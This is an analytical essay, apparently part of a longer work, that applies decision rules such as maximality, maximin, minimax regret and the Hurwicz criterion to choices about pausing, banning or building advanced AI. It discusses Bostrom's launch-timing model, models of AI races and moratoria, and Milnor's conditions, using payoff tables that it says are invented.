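The note objects that this result discards useful information. The range from 0.45 to 0.65 leans towards a pause, but the official gets the same verdict as someone who thinks the odds are exactly even. The verdict depends only on the two ends of the range, so searching for a probability that blocks a conclusion resembles motivated reasoning. The note suggests that maximality would be easier to accept as a principle of caution, on which someone acts only if the worst plausible case for the action beats the best plausible case for every alternative. But this principle is interval dominance, which would permit even more options than maximality does.

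The two officials are in slightly different positions, because someone with even odds would let any small advantage decide. DiGiovanni imagines that a letter calling for a pause has 34,000 signatures and gains 6,000 more. An official who thought the odds were exactly even should now favour a pause, if she takes the signatures as at least slight evidence for one. An official who could not weigh the arguments before can reasonably say that the extra signatures do not help her weigh them. This is the best reason to distinguish suspended judgment from indifference.

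A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on exactly where the range ends. According to the note, DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are vague, so 0.42 to 0.66 might describe the official's beliefs just as well. A difference of a few hundredths could then decide whether a pause is optional or compulsory. Some critics would ignore a small margin at each end. Dropping 0.06 from each end of the original range would give 0.51 to 0.59 and make the pause compulsory, but trimming the alternative by the same amount would give 0.48 to 0.60 and leave it optional. Trimming reduces the influence of extreme assignments but still leaves a sharp threshold.

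### Whether the rules permit almost anything

Maximality can exclude important options, although it does not do so in either example. The result in the pause example depends heavily on equal stakes. If a harmful pause would do twice as much damage as a helpful one would do good, supporting it would be worthwhile only if p were above two thirds. The whole range lies below that figure, so maximality would forbid supporting the pause. If a helpful pause would instead do twice as much good as a harmful one would do damage, the threshold would be one third and maximality would require support. All three options remain permitted only if the possible damage is between about 0.8 and 1.9 times the possible benefit.

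In the worked table, maximality also singles out one option for someone with less extreme beliefs. If she accepts the earlier range of expert medians, from 0.38% to 10%, it permits only building slowly. The criticism that maximality permits almost anything is therefore unfair to the rule on its own, though it is fair when the rule is combined with DiGiovanni's view of how little we know. He accepts that result.

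A different objection applies even when the range is well founded. Maximality ignores the size of the gains and losses once each option is better under some probabilities in the range. Suppose an action might prevent a group of people from being tortured for life, but in its worst credible case it adds a billionth of a second of torture. Maximality permits doing nothing, because doing nothing is slightly better at one end of the range. Hardly anyone would accept this. A defender can say that other duties forbid doing nothing, but it seems odd that the consequences alone provide no reason to act.

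Critics add that the rule faces a dilemma in ordinary life. If remote possibilities count, wearing a seat belt may be harmful under some credible probability assignment, and the rule would then permit not wearing one. If they do not count, effects must at some point become too distant or too strange to judge, and a tiny step past that point makes a required action optional. DiGiovanni can accept vagueness about where the point lies, as most people do about where childhood ends. But its location matters to a regulator, because an AI law has familiar effects on companies and unfamiliar ones on the next century.

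### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held the competition to test DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

Some entrants argued that we should act on our best guess even if we cannot fully justify it. They pointed out that unawareness affects every decision, and that people eat sandwiches without being able to list all the ways one might kill them. DiGiovanni had already answered that people understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. His critics replied that a hidden danger would by definition be missing from that understanding, and that no record matches a new case perfectly.

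The critics are right that no sharp boundary separates decisions about lunch from decisions about the distant future, but DiGiovanni's argument needs only a difference of degree. People have far more experience with sandwiches than with superintelligence, which nobody has built. Forecasters of elections and wars are in between. They make useful predictions without listing every possibility, and researchers can score their accuracy. DiGiovanni doubts that we can learn much from their success about the distant future, because nobody has scored forecasts of that kind. A government that asks only whether people will survive the next thirty years is closer to the forecasters' position than an altruist who tries to value the whole future.

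Another argument is that people can often judge well before they can explain their judgments well. Mathematicians often sense correctly that a statement is true long before anyone proves it, and people learned from evidence before Bayes's theorem appeared in 1763. But mathematicians find out whether their hunches were right when somebody proves or refutes the statement. People who judge the long-term effects of AI policy have had no comparable chance to correct themselves.

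Some critics also propose that unknown effects cancel out, since they are as likely to be good as bad. This resembles the principle of insufficient reason, but it is more plausible here because the comparison is between two similar policies. DiGiovanni answers in the discussion of *Cluelessness* that new information about our blind spots points in several directions at once, so the correct revision is ambiguous. He calls this "fundamentally different from 'no update'". Accepting his answer depends on whether one thinks that having unbalanced reasons of unknown strength on both sides differs from having balanced ones.

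Two entries treat unawareness as something people can reduce. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, models it as a lack of time to work out the implications of facts we already know, and argues that we can estimate how much we are missing and keep thinking until that amount is small. This model suits a committee that has not finished reading its evidence better than a government facing a technology whose relevant facts nobody has discovered. *The Learning Trap* simulates decision makers and finds that those who act become able to rank more of their options, while those who choose a default do not. The result favours small trials of AI policies, but a government could not learn this way from a policy that caused extinction.

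### Degrees of justification

The prize-winning reply closest to the subject of decision rules was Magnus Vinding's, which shared second place. He accepts sets of probabilities and rejects the conclusion that we have no reason to prefer an option that fails the test of maximality. On his view, support for an option comes in degrees. His simplest measure applies when the difference between two options ranges from a negative to a positive value:

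degree = (highest difference + lowest difference) / (highest difference − lowest difference).

The degree runs from −1 to 1. The pause has a degree of (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.5 compared with doing nothing. In the worked table, the difference between building slowly and a ban ranges from −6 to 42, which gives a degree of 0.75 in favour of building slowly. The action that could prevent torture has a degree of almost exactly 1. When maximality ranks one option above another, the degree is 1, so the two methods never contradict each other.

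To compare several options, Vinding uses the middle of each option's range of expected payoffs. Awkwardly, a ranking of AI policies could reverse under this rule when analysts added the risk of an asteroid strike to every option. Suppose that option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four probability assignments and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The middles of their ranges are 0 and −1, which favours A. Now suppose that a background event, which neither option affects, adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both. The middles become −1 for A and 0 for B, which favours B.

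Using the midpoint of the *difference* between the options avoids this reversal and gives A and B a tie before and after. But for two options this is the same as minimax regret, whose pairwise rankings of three options can form a cycle. Vinding offers his measures only as illustrations, and he may be right that a better one exists.

DiGiovanni's main answer is that the ends of the range are too vague for the middle to mean anything. When he compares the total consequences of two strategies, he sees no reason to think that the best case is further from zero than the worst. This reply is strong for the value of the whole future, where both ends are guesses, but weaker for the pause example, where the official has already said that her range leans one way.

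Vinding recommends researching these questions and building up money and skilled people that future altruists could use. DiGiovanni objects that even these strategies have side effects, for example on who controls powerful AI, that might outweigh their benefits. According to *Results*, the judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but did not substantially change their minds.

### Choosing among permitted policies

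A legislator who finds both slow building and a ban permissible still has to vote for something. Suspending judgment does not favour the status quo, and DiGiovanni does not treat inaction as privileged. Doing nothing may even amount to letting companies build fast, the one option that maximality excludes in the worked table.

She could apply another rule to the permitted options. Maxmin expected utility would select the ban and minimax regret would select building slowly, as before. Nakharutai and colleagues use regret to shorten a long list of permitted options to a number the decision maker chooses in advance. They prove that when she asks for one option, the rule always returns one that maximality permits. That option may be missing when she asks for more. In their example of five options, she gets the fourth if she asks for one, but the first and second if she asks for two.

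A government that uses a second rule to choose among the remaining policies still has to justify its attitude to ambiguity. But a poorly chosen attitude can do less harm, because maximality has already excluded every policy that is worse than some other policy at all credible probabilities.

Duties to particular people could also decide between unranked policies. Someone who has no idea whether an act serves the impartial good still has good reason to keep a promise or feed her children. A government might likewise give priority to its present citizens. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the distant future, but it would not settle whether to build or ban AI, because present citizens would benefit from cures and would also die in an extinction. It may even strengthen the case for building, since a ban's benefit to future generations would no longer count.

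One judge's remark shows that duties alone are not enough. Under a plausible morality, we should save two drowning children instead of one if all else is equal. Anyone who gives weight to such numbers must explain why the rescue's unknown later effects do not matter. One response, called *bracketing*, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The rescuer can then decide by the number of children, but a legislator would need to choose which effects of an AI law to set aside, and that choice might determine the result.

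Law and voting offer a different kind of reason to choose among the permitted policies, though neither is evidence that the chosen policy is safer. A treaty the country has already signed may exclude one of the options, and keeping it has value because other countries rely on it. A vote gives people with different values an equal say in a choice that the evidence leaves open. Telling a legislature that several policies are permissible is also risky, because the choice may then fall to whichever companies or campaigners can apply the most pressure. A public statement of which options are permitted, and which probabilities would exclude each one, would at least show voters what the decision depends on.

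### Sequences of permitted choices

Permissive rules can also lead people into trouble over time. Mogensen uses two bets described by the philosopher Adam Elga as an objection to maximality. Bet A pays $15 if a proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the same proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 either way.

Suppose that someone is offered two bets on a proposition whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Bet A has an expected value between −$2.50 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $7.50. Since each bet's expected value could be positive or negative, maximality permits her to decline each one. If she declines both, she gives up a certain $5, even if she knew from the start that she would be offered both. E-admissibility has the same problem. A person who used maxmin expected utility and planned ahead would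 accept both.

Something similar could happen with AI policy. Suppose a government bans AI, and a later one lifts the ban and builds slowly, after laboratories have closed and researchers have left. The delay lowers the payoff of successful slow building from 80 to 75, another invented figure. Maximality permits the ban. When the later government decides, lifting the ban has an expected payoff between 22.5 and 67.5, against 30 for keeping it, so maximality permits that too. But the two decisions together have payoffs of 75, 75 and 0, which are worse than building slowly from the beginning in two states and no better in the third.

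DiGiovanni suggests a remedy for people who care about consistency over time. Before acting, they should also exclude any currently permitted plan that was worse than some alternative from their earlier point of view. The bettor who has declined bet A must then accept bet B. The later government must keep the ban unless it has learned something new, because imposing the ban and lifting it without new evidence was never a permissible plan.

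This remedy works well for one person with a fixed set of probabilities. It is harder to apply to a country, because an election may bring in a government with a different set and no obvious duty to complete its predecessor's plan. The remedy also makes the first decision much more important. If the evidence leaves slow building and a ban unranked, whichever government acts first may settle the matter until new evidence appears, even if it chose for reasons unrelated to safety.

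## How the description of options and outcomes changes the verdict

Every rule needs a table of options, states and payoffs before it can recommend anything. Decision theory takes all three as given, and Dominitz and Manski call the given options a "predetermined choice set". In AI policy somebody has to decide what goes into the table, and informed people disagree about it. Two legislators who both use minimax regret can reach opposite conclusions because one counts only people alive today, or because one is choosing for the world and the other for her own country.

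### Disasters that only advanced AI could prevent

The worked table gives a ban 30 points in every state, as if a world without advanced AI faced no other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", because other powerful technologies would still threaten humanity under a ban. He expects that threat to grow but does not estimate its size. A safe superintelligence might reduce it by countering new bioweapons or helping governments avoid war.

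One way to include it is to add a state in which only advanced AI can prevent a coming disaster. In the table below, building AI is worth 50 in that state and a ban is worth 0. These numbers are invented, like the others.

| Option | Safe by default | Safe only if built slowly | Unsafe however built | Disaster only AI prevents | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
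| Build slowly | 80 | 80 | 0 | 50 | **30** |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Maximin favoured a ban before, but now it ranks all three options equally because every row contains a 0. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of building slowly, whose second-worst outcome is 50, compared with 30 for a ban. Minimax regret still favours building slowly, because the ban's regret in the new state is 50 and its maximum regret therefore stays at 70. The Hurwicz ranking changes most. A ban used to score 30 at every optimism weight α, but now it scores only 30α, so building fast ranks first at any weight above 0.

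However, if the disaster left enough survivors for a ban to be worth even 1 point, the tie would break and maximin would favour the ban again. The new state therefore matters to maximin only if the disaster is realistic and would be as bad as extinction. A legislator may reasonably doubt that such a disaster is realistic. But if she lists "unsafe however built" because some informed people take it seriously, she should apply the same standard to the dangers that a ban would leave in place.

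A legislator who has only a range of probabilities needs a higher chance of disaster before she switches from a ban to building slowly. Suppose the chance of the disaster lies between 0 and some upper limit and that, if no disaster is coming, the chance of "unsafe however built" lies between 0.1 and 0.7, as before. Maxmin expected utility compares the lowest expected utility of each option. For building slowly this is 24, at a disaster chance of 0 and an "unsafe" chance of 0.7. For a ban it is 30 × (1 − limit), at the upper limit on the disaster. She should therefore switch to building slowly once the limit exceeds 0.2. If she knew the chance of the disaster exactly, she would switch at about 11%, because that chance would also raise the expected utility of building slowly. Both figures are high for the probability of an extinction that only AI could prevent.

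A ban would also leave existing AI systems in place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of making AI more capable from the danger of staying at the present level. A pause stops the first and prolongs the second. In the paper's model, another month of delay is worthwhile if that month's safety research reduces the danger of later development by more than the extra month at the present level adds. A legislator under ignorance doesn't have the estimates of both dangers that this comparison needs, but the model still shows that a pause is not automatically the safe option.

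A decision table can leave out dangers that no one has identified yet. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes weighting each state by how fully it belongs in the table, and adding a residual state much like DiGiovanni's catch-all. This makes precise an old argument for precaution, that most surprises from an unfamiliar technology are unpleasant. Minimax regret then recommends the familiar option if the unfamiliar option's weighted regret in the residual state exceeds the familiar option's largest weighted regret in the named states.

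If the only options in the worked table were a ban and building slowly, the ban's largest regret in the named states would be 50. To change the verdict in the ban's favor, a surprise would have to make building slowly more than 50 points worse than a ban, which is impossible if the ban is worth 30 and nothing scores below 0. The precautionary argument would succeed only if the ban were worth much more. It also assumes that the unpleasant surprises come from building AI, but a world without AI may have them too.

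Difficulty in imagining a danger is a poor reason to leave it out of the table. Fearon, a sceptic, asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that we cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare still turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reply, and it supports listing strange dangers on both sides of the table.

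### Losses counted in years of life

Bostrom's paper also changes what counts as a loss by measuring outcomes in remaining years of life for people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work. He argues that, by this measure, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine.

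His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

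(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

The 97% figure depends on several assumptions besides the choice of whose lives count. A year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, the new medicine reaches everyone, and there is nothing to gain from waiting. Bostrom goes on to relax the last of these. In his next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year while people continue to die at the normal rate. The best policy is to launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

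(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is about 19%. If it halves the risk every year, it is about 3%, because a short wait then removes a great deal of danger. The table below gives some of the waiting times he calculates, with and without a discount of 3% a year on future years of life.

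| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 20%, discounted | Risk now 50% | Risk now 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest tolerable risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to 44%.

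A later version divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and the time between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing. The best pause at that point is usually between a few months and a few years. In many cases he would speed up the first stage to reach the second sooner, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

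All of these results come from maximising expected value, but other rules can use the same figures. Launching yields 1,400 years or 0, and never launching yields 40 either way. Maximin favours never launching, because its worst outcome is 40 years rather than 0. The largest regret is 40 years for launching and 1,360 for never launching, so minimax regret favours launching. The Hurwicz criterion also favours launching at any optimism weight above about 0.03. Changing only the discount rate can reverse the minimax regret verdict. At 3%, the largest regret is about 18 years for launching and about 14 for never launching, so the rule favours never launching.

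Building slowly, which delays the launch, can be added as a third option. By Bostrom's formula, a successful launch after ten years is worth about 1,100 years of life to the average person today, or 79 on the worked table's scale, close to the invented 80. Across the table's three states, the largest regret is then about 1,100 years for building fast, 300 for building slowly and 1,360 for never building, so minimax regret again favours building slowly.

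### Objections to Bostrom's measure

Most published criticism is about what is left out when outcomes are measured in years of life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that no count of healthy years includes, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom argues that concern for children is roughly balanced by concern for ageing parents, but this argument applies only to relatives who are already alive.

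Another commenter argued that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the measure is the whole truth and wants to examine one part of a complicated ethics at a time. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter accepted this but correctly pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, a distinction Bostrom's model doesn't account for.

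Modest concern for humanity's future does little to change Bostrom's undiscounted result, but it is a serious objection once people also care less about distant years. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of her own life, and that never launching would secure it. The highest tolerable risk becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + V). Lowering it to 10% requires a V of about 12,200 years, roughly 300 times her remaining life. With 3% discounting, valuing humanity's survival at about six times her remaining life is enough.

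In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right about that, either the 1,400 years are worth far less to most people than Bostrom assumes, or people object to others gambling with their lives whatever the odds. Changing a payoff can't answer the second objection, because it is about who has the right to choose.

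Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting up a defence in advance, since he can answer any complaint about recklessness by saying that he only calculated what one ethical view implies. The text offers some support for this. In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the version he posted for discussion has "plausible".

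In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also mean the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would be an improvement if the other four lived 1,400 years each, because they would live 5,600 years in total, more than the 4,000 that all 100 would live without it. Few people would accept this. Bostrom also discusses giving extra weight to the worst off, but he thinks this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have least to lose.

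A single figure for the whole population hides conflicts between people's interests. With 3% discounting, the same formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 76%, while someone with sixty years left should accept at most 34%.

The strongest reply to the critics is that their own scale also contains a moral choice. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the case against fast development to the belief that risks to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight. People who hold that belief rank extinction far below every other outcome, while people who reject it can treat extinction as eight billion individual deaths, to be compared with other deaths, and no experiment will show which group is right.

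### The value of a permanent ban

Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, because each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. A ban would then lose everything superintelligence could offer, and someone who shares his view of those benefits might lower the ban's payoff from 30 to 1.

The ban is still the best option under maximin, and building slowly is still best under minimax regret. The largest regret from building slowly falls from 30 to 20, while the ban's rises from 70 to 99. Under the Hurwicz criterion, building fast now beats the ban once the optimism weight exceeds 0.01, rather than 0.30.

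The published models of Bostrom and Jones imply very different payoffs for a future without advanced AI. The next table is the worked table with these payoffs substituted and the others unchanged.

| Basis for the ban's payoff | Payoff | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Hurwicz switch to building fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 3 | Ban | Build slowly | Build slowly | 0.03 |
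| Original worked table | 30 | Ban | Build slowly | Build slowly | 0.30 |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 56 | Ban | Ban | Ban | 0.56 |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, longer lives | 70 | Ban | Ban | Ban | 0.70 |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, wealth only | 93 | Ban | Ban | Ban | 0.93 |

Maximin's recommendation never changes, which its supporters may count as a strength. It would require the same sacrifice from someone who thinks a ban is nearly worthless as from someone who thinks it is almost as good as success.

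The word "ban" also covers policies with very different values. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. On his undiscounted figures, a ban lifted after 51 years and followed by certain success would be worth 30, ten times as much as a permanent one. Someone who counts future generations would value such a ban far more, because a fifty-year delay loses very little of the value they count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction.

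A legislator who does not know how long a ban would last should therefore not assign it a single payoff. She could list "the ban ends when safety improves" and "the ban becomes permanent" as separate states, or propose a law that expires unless a later legislature renews it. An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also helps impatient companies wait the ban out.

### One country instead of the world

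The options in the worked table are policies for the whole world, which no single government can choose. A national government can build slowly or hold back, and its rivals will be reckless or restrained. In the table for this national choice, again with invented payoffs, building slowly gives a country some protection if its rivals are reckless, but it sets off a race if they would have shown restraint.

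| Option | Reckless rivals | Restrained rivals | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build slowly | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Hold back | 0 | 60 | **10** |

Maximin favours building slowly and minimax regret favours holding back, the opposite of what each recommended for the world as a whole. Under the Hurwicz criterion, more optimism led to building in the worked table, but here it leads to holding back, because a country gets its best payoff when it and its rivals all hold back. The criterion favours holding back at any optimism weight above one third.

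Opponents of a moratorium usually deny that restraint would be worth so much. If restraint were worth only 35 when rivals were restrained, building slowly would dominate it and no rule would recommend restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of argument to the American Enterprise Institute, which warned that a moratorium by one country alone would give "an enormous advantage to China".

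A rival's behaviour is also not quite a state, because a country can influence it. Holding back may persuade rivals to do the same, and racing may provoke them. If rivals always copied the country, its options would be worth 10 for mutual building and 60 for mutual restraint, and every rule would favour restraint. If rivals ignored what it did, the table above would be right. Real rivals are probably somewhere in between. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual way to analyse them.

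### Models of races and moratoria

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning. Losing control of the technology means a loss of C for both countries. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing country wins and zero if a pausing country wins. Racing makes a country more likely to win, especially if people are fairly certain how much capability a superintelligence requires.

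When the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the uncertainty is low, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Whatever the other does, each country does best to race if C is below about 1.6 and to pause if C is above about 8.9. In between, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which a country with a comfortable lead pauses and its rival races to catch up.

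For a country that cannot predict its rival, the choice of decision rule matters in the middle range. With C at 3, the model's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Option | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Pause | −0.19 | 0.50 |

This has the same pattern as the invented table for one country. Maximin favours racing, and minimax regret narrowly favours pausing, with a largest regret of 0.16 against 0.17. Minimax regret favours a pause once C is above about 2.9, while maximin does so only above 8.9. A leader who prepares for the worst would therefore keep racing at levels of danger where a leader who wants to avoid regret would pause.

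The thresholds also depend on how the prize is described. If losing the race still brought 30% of the benefits of winning, the range in which the choice depends on trust would begin at about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires lowers the upper threshold from 8.9 to about 2.2. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on the fear of a rival's total victory. Roussel and colleagues note that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

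Two features of the model make a moratorium look better than it may be. Pausing removes all danger from a country's own AI, and when both countries pause, one of them still wins a safe superintelligence. The model's pause is therefore closer to building slowly with guaranteed success than to a ban worth 30. Roussel and colleagues also cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes between 2023 and 2025 as evidence that leaders increasingly fear losing control. These show growing concern but not how large C is for the leaders who would have to sign, and Trump's statements in 2026 suggest the opposite.

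Earlier models disagree about what kind of game the AI race is. As Roussel and colleagues summarise them, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that countries competing closely neglect safety, and that knowing more about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argued that racing is so dangerous for everyone that each country is better off holding back if it can trust the others to do the same. A treaty has to overcome each country's temptation to cheat if the first view is right, but if the second is right, it mainly has to assure each country that the others will hold back too.

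Trust may also become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. In its main case, racing has an 80% chance of ending in a global catastrophe, compared with 6.7% after a mutual pause of two years and 2.3% after three. These figures depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety improves, so they cannot establish the real odds. The more useful result is that the time needed to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 after two years of compliance, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The last review date the agreement could support is about 19 months in, although the proposed pause lasts 36. A pause worth 60 in its first year may be worth much less in its third, even if nobody has cheated.

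The decision maker might also be a company. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause would come from a leading developer that used part of its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. It would also be short, since he estimates that current leads are a few months.

### Which descriptions can be mistaken

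Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a disaster could strike a world without AI, whether a safe AI could prevent it, and whether rivals would respond to restraint, even if nobody knows the answers yet. Omitting a credible state is a mistake, and a recommendation that depends on the omission is a poor one. Maximin's case for a ban is therefore weak unless its supporters can explain why no comparable disaster threatens a world without AI.

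Who is deciding is also mostly a matter of fact, although writers often blur it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats the proposed superintelligence treaty as a collective decision by the heads of government of the countries developing frontier AI. Yet it lists falling behind countries that do not sign as a cost, and that is a cost of one country's choice to sign. If the governments are choosing together, they can fall behind only countries outside the group, and if each is choosing alone, a worldwide ban is not one of its options.

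Minimax regret depends on who is choosing, because regret is measured against the best payoff available to that chooser in each state. When negotiators can obtain a binding treaty, mutual restraint becomes achievable and the regret of racing grows. Without such a treaty, an official who measures her country's choices against a worldwide ban is blaming it for not doing something it could not do.

More evidence about AI will not settle whose lives count, how much distant years matter or how bad extinction is beyond the deaths it causes, because these are moral questions. It can still be wrong for an official to answer them inconsistently. If her government plans for centuries when it buries nuclear waste, she needs a special reason to ignore future generations when it licenses AI. She also holds her office on behalf of other people, so her private view of what 1,400 years of life is worth has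 no more authority than anyone else's.

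## Whether any one rule can be shown to be right

Two legislators can agree on every option, state and payoff and still vote for different AI policies because one uses maximin and the other uses minimax regret. To persuade the other, each needs a reason for her rule that does not depend on the policy it recommends in this case. Decision theorists have looked for such reasons by listing conditions that any sensible rule should meet and checking which rules meet them.

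### Milnor's ten conditions

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made a study of this kind for the RAND Corporation, treating the unknown state as the move of an indifferent opponent. The version he published in 1954 has ten conditions and compares four rules: equal probabilities, maximin, the Hurwicz criterion and minimax regret. All four meet six of the conditions:

- The rule ranks all the options, without cycles.
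- The ranking does not depend on what the options and states are called.
- An option that is better in every state ranks higher.
- The ranking does not jump. If A ranks above B while a payoff moves closer and closer to some value, B does not overtake A when the payoff reaches it.
- Changing the units or the zero point of the payoff scale makes no difference.
- Adding an option that an existing one dominates does not reorder the others.

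The rules differ on the other four.

| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any option leaves the order of the others unchanged | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Raising every option's payoff by the same amount in one state changes nothing | Meets | Breaks | Breaks | Meets |
| Splitting a state into duplicates changes nothing | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets |
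| An option halfway between two equally good ones is no worse than they are | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets |

The Hurwicz column assumes an optimism weight above 0, since a weight of 0 is maximin.

No rule can meet all ten conditions. The proof of the Arrow and Hurwicz theorem showed that if neither the names of states nor duplicate states matter, an option that succeeds in two states ranks no higher than one that succeeds in a single state. An option that pays (10, 0, 10) then ranks only as high as one that pays (10, 0, 0), even though it pays 10 more in the third state.

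If adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state never changes the ranking, the extra 10 in the third state cannot improve an option, whatever the payoffs in the first two. Since the states' names don't matter, the same is true of an extra 10 in each of those states. Adding 10 in each state in turn therefore leaves (10, 10, 10) ranked no higher than (0, 0, 0), even though it is better in every state. The argument combines comparisons between different pairs of options, which is legitimate only if adding options does not reorder the old ones.

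Equal probabilities, maximin and minimax regret each break one condition, and the Hurwicz criterion breaks two. The number of conditions a rule breaks is a poor guide, because it depends on how Milnor wrote the list. His dominance condition covers only options that are better in *every* state. Suppose that in the worked table building slowly scored 80, 80 and 0, and a clumsier version of it scored 70, 80 and 0. Nobody should be indifferent between them, yet maximin, the Hurwicz criterion and minimax regret all rank them equally. Equal probabilities meets the stricter form of dominance, but Gustafsson points out that the other three rules break it for this kind of reason.

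Leximin also meets the stricter form, but its ranking can jump. As the value of a ban falls from 30 towards 0, leximin keeps choosing the ban until the value reaches exactly 0, when it switches to building slowly, which is 80 points better in two states. Someone who thinks no amount of prosperity can match the value of survival may accept that jump. Sunstein concludes that the formal work has not ruled out maximin as a rational rule. It has not ruled out the other rules either, for anyone willing to give up the condition that their preferred rule violates.

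### A refuge that favours no policy

The condition about equal additions is the one maximin breaks, and it is less familiar than the others. Suppose a government has already paid for a refuge that would add 40 points to every policy if AI is unsafe however people build it. This figure is invented, like the rest of the table. A real refuge would probably do more good after a disaster than under a ban, but adding the same amount to every policy tests this condition on its own.

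| Option | Safe by default | Safe only if built slowly | Unsafe, with refuge | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Build slowly | 80 | 80 | 40 | **40** | **30** |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

Without the refuge, the worst payoffs were 0, 0 and 30, so maximin recommended a ban. With it, they are 0, 40 and 30, so maximin recommends building slowly. The Hurwicz rule now ranks building slowly first at any optimism weight below two thirds, which it never did before. The refuge favours no policy, since a ban is still 30 points better than building slowly in the right-hand column. Minimax regret gives the same recommendation as before because every regret stays the same.

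Critics of maximin can say that the legislature should ignore anything its vote cannot affect. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the vote counts or an international body imposes the crash programme described earlier, worth 20, 20 and 85. If the vote counts, maximin favours a ban. But if the legislature must vote before the toss, the expected payoffs are 60, 10 and 42.5 for building fast, 50, 50 and 42.5 for building slowly, and 25, 25 and 57.5 for a ban. Maximin now favours building slowly, even though it favours a ban in the only case where the vote makes a difference.

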